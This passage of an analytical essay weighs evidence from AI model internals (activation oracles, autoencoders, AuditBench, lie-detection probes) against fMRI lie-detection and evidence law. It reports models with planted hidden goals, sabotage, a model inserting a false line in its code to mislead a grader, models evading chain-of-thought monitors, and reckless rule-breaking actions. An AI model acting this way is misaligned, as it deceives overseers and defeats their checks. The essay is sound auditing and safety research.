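Later work suggests that success in the original audit depended largely on the training data. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching for incriminating documents. In Fraser-Taliente's own tests, agents that could search only the early training data often entered "reward model"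 and found the Oxford study almost at once. If a goal emerged by accident, the training data might contain no such document.

### Translating activations into sentences

An activation oracle lets an investigator put questions to a model's activations in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations from the suspect model into a second model's prompt, in place of words. If v is an activation from the suspect and h is the oracle's own activation at that position, the oracle continues from

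h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, so that every inserted activation has the same relative strength. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions and guesses at nearby words.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. On models that hint at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. Methods that used no internals still did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle will usually answer even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express doubt.

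An auditing tool may give a correct answer without drawing on the model's internal state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which a model solved maths problems with or without all the necessary information. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case, so the words were the same but the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information. It seems to have relied mostly on nearby text, much as a polygraph examiner who has read the case file may judge the suspect from the file instead of the chart. It did better on a model that researchers had pushed slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting the change before a reader of the output could.

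An oracle may also inherit a blind spot from the model it examines. Karvonen and colleagues built theirs from ordinary models and applied them to altered copies, but a developer may have no version of the model from before the problem arose. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, oracles trained from models that already had an odd behaviour rarely identified it. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a similar failure with hidden words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data has so far only modestly reduced vague and invented answers.

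Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a different method, the natural language autoencoder, which needs no question. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error

|h − ĥ|²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. An investigator who asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian has suggested an answer, whereas this method gives no such cue. The descriptions still contain inventions. They may quote sentences that never appeared, and their general themes are more reliable than their details.

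Agents using this tool found the hidden objective in Marks's model without access to its training data, and the tool's training text did not include the invented documents. The tool's description of a recipe with added chocolate, for example, might mention "known reward model biases". This is the best evidence so far that a model's internals can support a finding of a hidden objective. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not help in the same test.

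The researchers had some advantages over a developer facing an unknown goal. They knew from earlier work which layer to examine, and reward models did not appear in the output of a tool trained on a later layer. They had also extended the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they found that the original scheme gave it too little. Their main tool helped agents explain the odd behaviours they found, but did not help them find significantly more.

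### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A method tuned to one model may fail on the next, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

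| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation and automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a helper model to write many varied prompts, and none of them reads activations. For example, a prompt may ask the model being audited to continue a document or write the user's next message. Agents used this method to catch the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. When it had to write the user's part, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

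Tools that read or alter activations helped only with the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, agents using the tools did slightly worse than agents using conversation alone. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool of any kind improved success on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

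The agents caused some of these failures. Sparse autoencoders correctly highlighted features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agents kept asking generic questions. In other cases the tools worked well. Agents found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs through conversation, in eight with sparse autoencoders, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with two of the automated prompting tools.

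Every AuditBench model has something to find, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore measure a kind of sensitivity, without a corresponding false positive rate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. An auditor who wrongly flagged 22 percent of harmless models would still clear both about 60 percent of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

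### What developers report from inside their models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic now includes evidence from activations in its cards. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on suppressing the model's internal signs that it is being tested and on comparing its internals with another model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe findings from the audits of Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, more fully.

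| Claim | Signal | Label | Causal test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so | Descriptions of 50 activations per transcript | "Evaluation aware", by an AI grader | Steering, and more realistic prompts | 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts flagged |
| Opus 4.6 ignores a tool's wrong answer | Descriptions, and a trace of influential features | Recalling its own earlier answer | Estimated influence of features | None for this single case |
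| Mythos Preview tries to mislead a grader | Descriptions of activations | Treating a false statement as a trick | None on this transcript | None for this single case |

The first claim has the most support. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97 percent. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed signs of suspicion, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned any. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests tended to reduce the signs, which is what we would expect if the signs track what the model believes.

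The error rate is less certain than the 4 percent in the table suggests. Two of the 50 transcripts were flagged, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. The flagging rule also magnifies small errors, because one suspicious description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description had an independent one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5 percent of innocent transcripts would be flagged. The method can also miss cases. On a test in which the model might blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model expressed in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

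The second claim shows how a label can mislead when read alone. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the moment it gave the answer. A separate analysis traced the answer to a calculation the model had made before using the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

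In the third case, the instructions prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The activation descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. The false line is already suspicious, and the internal evidence adds a possible reason for it.

In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, a newer model, Anthropic makes the broader claim that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This awareness would not establish a motive, because a model could know that an action breaks a rule and take it to finish the user's task, out of habit, or for some purpose of its own. Feature names can make the claim sound more psychological than it is. *White-Box Interpretability*,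 a set of notes on the methods used for Mythos Preview, lists features called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "avoiding suspicion". The guilt feature, however, might respond to guilt as a subject in a novel or a court report.

Models from one company also do much of this work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models to describe activations, grade the descriptions and conduct the audit. Evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions, a concern that *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also raises about a later card.

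OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, or chain of thought, mostly when researchers told them to try. It concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

### What changing the activations can prove

A feature that appears whenever a model hides something may be unrelated to the model's reason for hiding it. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares responses in which Sheshadri's replica of the audited model conceals something with responses in which it confesses. Forty-three features differed, even after a strict correction for the number tested. But some of them reflected language patterns that the original model already had, so they may track how an evasive answer is worded. Inferring a motive from such features raises the problem of reverse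 inference again.

Researchers can go further by changing the activations and watching what the model does. In steering, which Dingeto used on multiple-choice questions, they add a direction v to the activations with some strength α:

a′ = a + αv

If v is only a by-product of the behaviour, adding or removing it should make little difference. If the behaviour changes more than it does with random directions of the same size, v or something closely tied to it probably helps produce the behaviour. fMRI scans alone can't provide this kind of evidence.

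Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, which did appear in descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction instead. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. The effect was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

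This is good evidence that information about the reward influenced the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reward was the model's objective. The model might instead have treated the formula as a sign of what the system prompt's writer preferred, and followed that preference. Changing "reward" to "penalty" should reverse the answer in either case, so the reversal doesn't favor either explanation. Researchers could distinguish the two with a prompt in which the writer states a preference for odd numbers but an automated grader rewards even ones.

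The experiments on evaluation awareness have the same ambiguity. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, which would be worrying. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, and suppressing the awareness would then remove a useful skill. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes both explanations from Anthropic and says the second shouldn't be so difficult to test.

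Steering can also create false evidence. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. Police interrogators can similarly get false confessions by pressing a suspect until he says what they expect to hear.

### The brain scan and its limits

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped that developers would eventually be able to give a model a "brain scan", a check-up highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He argued that nobody can read a model's intentions from its code, because developers train models instead of designing them piece by piece, and that a model's behaviour might not show that it is deceptive. He was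 encouraged that researchers had found millions of features and that some teams in the blind audit had made good use of interpretability.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Smith's co-authors, argued against this kind of hope a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He wrote that existing tools explain activations imperfectly and that researchers have no good way of knowing what they have missed. They might find signs of deception, but they could not rule it out if they found none. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either. He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

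Results since then mostly support Nanda on reliability. Fraser-Taliente's descriptions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations, and a hidden goal could lie in the unexplained remainder. The researchers add that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger for a secret behaviour, in a form that no description can express. On AuditBench, the best tools did not use the model's internals.

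Amodei has a stronger case that such tools are needed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Finding the hidden objective in Marks's model without the training data was real progress towards such techniques. But the agents that found it were investigating a model that had a hidden objective, and an auditor who finds nothing in a new model still has to work out how often the same search would miss one.

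## What standard of proof each use of internal evidence needs

The acceptable miss rate in a search for hidden goals depends on what someone will do with the result. Legal scholars faced the same issue when companies began selling fMRI lie tests. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen found in 2013 that nearly every independent researcher thought the tests were not ready for criminal trials. Scholars disagreed, however, about what would make them ready.

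### The scholars' dispute over brain scans

In *To Tell the Truth* (Scientific American, December 2010), Stanford law professor Henry Greely argued for banning all brain-scan lie detection outside research until rigorous, independent tests had proved the method. About 25 studies had linked lying to blood flow in the brain, but they pointed to different regions and all took place in laboratories. Greely worried more about uses outside the courtroom, such as in investigations, business deals and marriages, because they could affect millions of lives.

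Langleben and Moriarty were more concerned with measuring the missing error rates. They thought the laboratory results were promising and called for controlled trials at several centres, like those used to test new medical treatments. Their position is compatible with Greely's, since his ban would have exempted research.

Frederick Schauer, a law professor at the University of Virginia, objected to letting scientists' standards settle a legal question. Rakoff (2026), a federal judge, recounts the argument in *Fred Schauer*. Jurors already judge witnesses by their demeanour, which many studies have found unreliable. If a judge excludes a mediocre test, jurors fall back on what Schauer called "the nonscience that lurks in the heads of judges and jurors", which may be worse than the test.

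Schauer also thought the required accuracy should depend on how the evidence is used. In an example in *Schauer* (University of Virginia School of Law), he took 60 percent as a conservative estimate of fMRI's accuracy. He considered that too low to prove guilt, but high enough to raise a reasonable doubt when the defence offers the result.

The principle is sound, but the example is weaker than it looks. If the test correctly classifies 60 percent of liars and 60 percent of honest people, passing it divides the odds of guilt by only 1.5. A juror who was 95 percent sure of guilt before the pass would be about 93 percent sure after it. A defendant could also take the test repeatedly in private and report only a pass. With three independent attempts, a guilty person would pass at least once 78 percent of the time and an innocent person 94 percent of the time, so the reported pass would divide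 the odds by only 1.2.

Rakoff also has reservations, because Schauer's approach implies overruling *Daubert*, which Rakoff credits with keeping a lot of junk science away from juries. But he thinks Schauer would have been right about the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. Scientists working in secret for the FBI developed a new way to match the spores to a laboratory sample. The suspect died before any trial, and Rakoff thinks both *Daubert* and *Frye* would probably have kept the evidence out, because no outsider had tested the technique.

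An AI company's in-house method for reading its own model may be in a similar position. But Schauer expected opposing lawyers and rival experts to attack any experimental science that a judge admitted. When a company decides whether to release a model, there may be no one to challenge its method unless the company gives outside evaluators access.

The dispute was about both facts and values. As an essay in the volume by Bizzi and colleagues points out, scientists can measure a test's error rates and how they change with circumstances, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether those rates are too high for a court.

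### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also distinguish between uses. Under what they call the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among many. A moderately accurate detector is good enough for this use, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than only to lies, because auditors can follow up its results with other methods.

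Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a less than 5 percent probability that the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The researchers consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach, since most of their detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

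To find out what the strong hope would require, they sketched a structured argument, a format engineers use to justify the safety of hazardous systems. Each claim rests on narrower claims, and those rest on evidence or stated assumptions. The evidence would come from a contest in which a red team builds models, some of which lie, and a blue team tries to identify the lies without too many false alarms. The results would give an estimate of how often the detector misses a lie. Applying that estimate to a model in real use requires further assumptions.

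Cooney and colleagues identify three main gaps. The red team has to prove that its models are lying, which requires another form of lie detection. A capable model might also recognise the contest and tell lies that are easy to catch, saving subtler ones for later. The researchers knew of no direct study of this problem in lie detection. They are somewhat hopeful because anyone can check whether a model has evaded a detector, so the red team could train its models to evade as well as they can. But that training might make it harder to establish what the models believe.

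The remaining gap is that a leading company trains its models with far more computing power and data than a red team has. If the company's training happens to favour lies that detectors miss, it may produce better-hidden lies than the red team can. Letting the red team train directly against the detector might compensate for this, but nobody knows how much.

All three gaps would tend to make a detector look better than it is, so their effects add up. Mislabelled test cases can make a detector look worse than it is, because a good detector will seem to fail on them. But developers can't assume the two kinds of error cancel out.

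### What a clean result is worth

Suppose auditors search a model for a hidden goal and find nothing. Let p be the probability of a hidden goal before the search, s the search's sensitivity and c its specificity. Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains:

P(goal | clean) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c)

If p is 20 percent and c is 99 percent, a search with 79 percent sensitivity leaves

0.20 × 0.21 / (0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05

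or 5 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent takes a sensitivity of about 99.6 percent. The table gives the sensitivity needed for other starting points, with specificity still at 99 percent.

| Probability before the search | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Already there | 81% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows the right starting probability. Security agencies can at least count the spies they have caught, but developers have no comparable record of models with hidden goals of their own. The 20 percent figure is a judgment, so two people who accept the same test results can reasonably disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

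Current methods fall well short of these figures. With the best tools in AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, agents succeeded 58 percent of the time. If it found nothing, a search with that sensitivity and a specificity of 99 percent would lower the probability from 20 percent to about 10 percent. AuditBench did not measure specificity.

Showing that a search is highly sensitive also takes many test cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that a search catches at least 79 percent of hidden goals, researchers would need to test it on 13 different goals without a miss. To show that it catches at least 99.6 percent, they would need about 750. AuditBench has 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, so even a perfect score would barely support the lower figure, and only if the goal that worries the developer resembled those 14. A thousand transcripts from one model with a planted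 goal would not help much, because they all concern the same goal.

The reliability of a clean result depends mainly on sensitivity. If specificity fell from 99 to 80 percent, the sensitivity needed for a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden goal from 20 to 5 percent would rise only from 79 to 83 percent. The reliability of an alarm depends much more on specificity. With those sensitivities, the probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal would be about 95 percent at the higher specificity and 51 percent at the lower. A tool could therefore be good enough to raise an alarm but not to clear a model, or the reverse.

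### Why repeating the search doesn't solve the problem

Repeated runs of a search on one model are not independent. The model has the same weights each time, and the detector learned from the same examples, so whatever hid the goal from one run will probably hide it from the next. For example, a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again. If each run of the 79 percent search did have an independent chance of catching the goal, four runs that found nothing would lower the probability that the model has the goal from 20 percent to about 0.05 percent.

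Suppose the search can never find 10 percent of possible goals, and on each run has an 88 percent chance of finding any of the others. Its overall sensitivity on a single run is still about 79 percent. After k runs, the share of goals that it has missed every time is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12ᵏ

which approaches 10 percent but never falls below it. If a harmless model that passes once keeps passing, the probability of a hidden goal levels off at about 2.5 percent, however often the auditors repeat the search. To reach 0.1 percent, the share of goals that the search can never find would have to be below about 0.4 percent.

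Adding a different method helps only if it catches goals that the existing one misses. Researchers can measure this by testing both methods on the same planted goals and counting how many both miss. Multiplying the two miss rates instead would assume that the methods' misses are independent, which is what the researchers need to establish.

### "This model has no hidden goal" under *Daubert*

Suppose an audit finds no hidden goal in a model, and an expert wants to testify in federal court that the model has none. The judge would probably first ask whether anyone can test that claim. Finding one hidden goal would refute it, but no search covers every goal a model might have. Auditors can test a narrower claim, such as that their procedure finds a certain kind of planted goal in 80 percent of the models that have one. The expert would then have to show how far that result supports the broader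 claim.

Peer review and publication would partly help the expert. Cooney and colleagues found the mistake in the Apollo probe's threshold because its builders had published their code, whereas Farwell never disclosed how he calculated his MERMER. But outsiders can't repeat a search of a commercial model's activations without access to them. A company's finding about its own model may therefore get much less scrutiny than the general method it used.

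The biggest weakness is that researchers don't know how often audits miss goals that arise by accident during training. They have measured this only for some audits, using goals that other researchers planted.

Published audits differ in the tools they use, the number of attempts they allow and what they count as success. Japanese police examiners, by contrast, follow a standard format. Auditors could do something similar by choosing their tools, thresholds and number of runs in advance and reporting every result.

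Many specialists agree that evidence from activations can provide useful clues, but their agreement does not show general acceptance of the different claim before the court. Neel Nanda denies that interpretability can reliably rule out deception, and Dario Amodei described a dependable "brain scan" for models as a hope for 2027.

A judge could weigh these factors differently, but the error rate alone would make the claim hard to admit as evidence. The same research could support more modest testimony, such as that two methods that find most planted goals of a certain kind found none in this model. That opinion would stay much closer to the data.

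### A draft rule for evidence produced by AI

Federal judges have considered extending these reliability requirements to AI output. An expert who relies on AI already has to satisfy Rule 702. But no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It could cover a probe's score if the witness were a technician who ran the probe but didn't know how reliable it was.

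The draft's explanatory note, printed in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, is more detailed than the *Daubert* factors. A judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, but the party offering it may overcome this with an expert's account of how the system was trained and studies showing a low error rate. A probe whose workings nobody fully understands could therefore qualify, but only with validation that probes for hidden goals still lack.

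The draft may never become a rule. The advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Some critics feared that it would make routine evidence such as location data harder to admit. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but recommended no action for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At a hearing on 15 October, experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software output (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By early November, officials were moving towards shelving the project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

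### Courts can exclude evidence, but developers still have to decide

When a court excludes a lie test, the jury considers the other evidence and acquits the defendant if that doesn't prove guilt. A developer who disregards a probe's result still has to decide whether to release the model, perhaps relying on behavioural tests that a deceptive model could pass. But there is no established rule for what to do when the evidence is inadequate. Someone has to choose whether the developer must show that the model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous.

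Some legal reasons for excluding brain-based lie detection don't apply to AI developers. In 2010 a state judge in Brooklyn refused to admit an fMRI report that supported a witness's honesty, because only the jury may judge a witness's credibility. He would have excluded even a reliable test. Developers have no jury's role to protect, so they should accept results from a sufficiently accurate detector.

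The harm done by each kind of error also depends on the use. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal, which is why Schauer thought weak evidence might help to acquit someone but not to convict. With a dangerous AI system, wrongly clearing it may be the worse mistake. Suppose releasing a model with a hidden goal would do 100 times as much damage as a delay, and the delay would prevent that damage. The developer should then delay whenever the probability of a hidden goal is above 1 percent.

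Schauer's 60 percent test would make no difference to a developer who starts at a probability of 20 percent. An alarm would raise the probability to 27 percent and a clean result would lower it to 14 percent, both far above the 1 percent that would justify a delay. But if other evidence had brought the probability down to 0.8 percent, an alarm from the same test would raise it to 1.2 percent, enough to justify a delay. Weak evidence can change a close decision, and a developer needs even less of it to justify a step that takes little effort, such as reading more transcripts.

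Developers can have good reason to consider evidence that a court would exclude, but they can still overrate it. Many of the officials who met with the National Research Council believed that passing a polygraph cleared an employee. If a clean scan leads a developer to drop other safeguards, it could make releasing the AI system more dangerous, even though the scan provides some information. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding before the scan how to act on each result and by estimating how often the scan would miss a hidden goal.

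### Brains and networks

Developers can examine an AI model in ways researchers can't examine a brain. They can record every activation exactly, while fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly. They can also return the model to the same starting point, change one word of the question or alter an activation, and see whether the answer changes.

Because of these advantages, several objections to fMRI evidence apply less strongly to neural networks. For example, researchers don't need to average many subjects to get a clear signal, and they can compare two conditions that differ much less than a volunteer's lies and truths do. So a court's doubts about brain scans are not a good reason to expect every attempt to read a network to fail. Cooney and colleagues think models probably represent whether their current output is honest.

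But even a complete recording of a network's activations has to be interpreted. When a volunteer in a scanner says that he lied, the researcher understands him because both of them know what it is like to believe one thing and say another. Researchers can't assume that a network shares this experience, and its activations may not distinguish truths, lies and goals in the way people do. The probes that scored obedient wrong answers as more honest than disobedient right ones may have detected a distinction that plays a larger role in the model's processing than honesty does.

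A hidden goal could be even harder to recognise. Suppose a model sabotages its developer's work only when two tendencies coincide: finishing tasks no matter what and avoiding correction. Neither tendency is a plan for sabotage, and the network might have no single pattern that represents a hidden goal. A probe trained on models with one planted goal could miss the combination.

The patterns may also differ from one model to the next. The Apollo probe's design, for example, worked much less well on Claude Haiku 3.5 than on Llama 3.3 70B. Human brains also vary, and fMRI researchers struggle to apply group results to individuals, but people share a common biology. Developers can change the structure and training of each new network, so they need to validate the detector again for each one.

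Developers could avoid part of this problem by making claims about behaviour instead of motives. For example, they might show that suppressing an internal pattern stops a model from sabotaging code in a range of tests, without having to decide whether the pattern is a goal, a belief or something without a human name. The finding could justify a safeguard in similar situations, but it would be less useful in unfamiliar ones, where knowing what the model was trying to achieve would help most.
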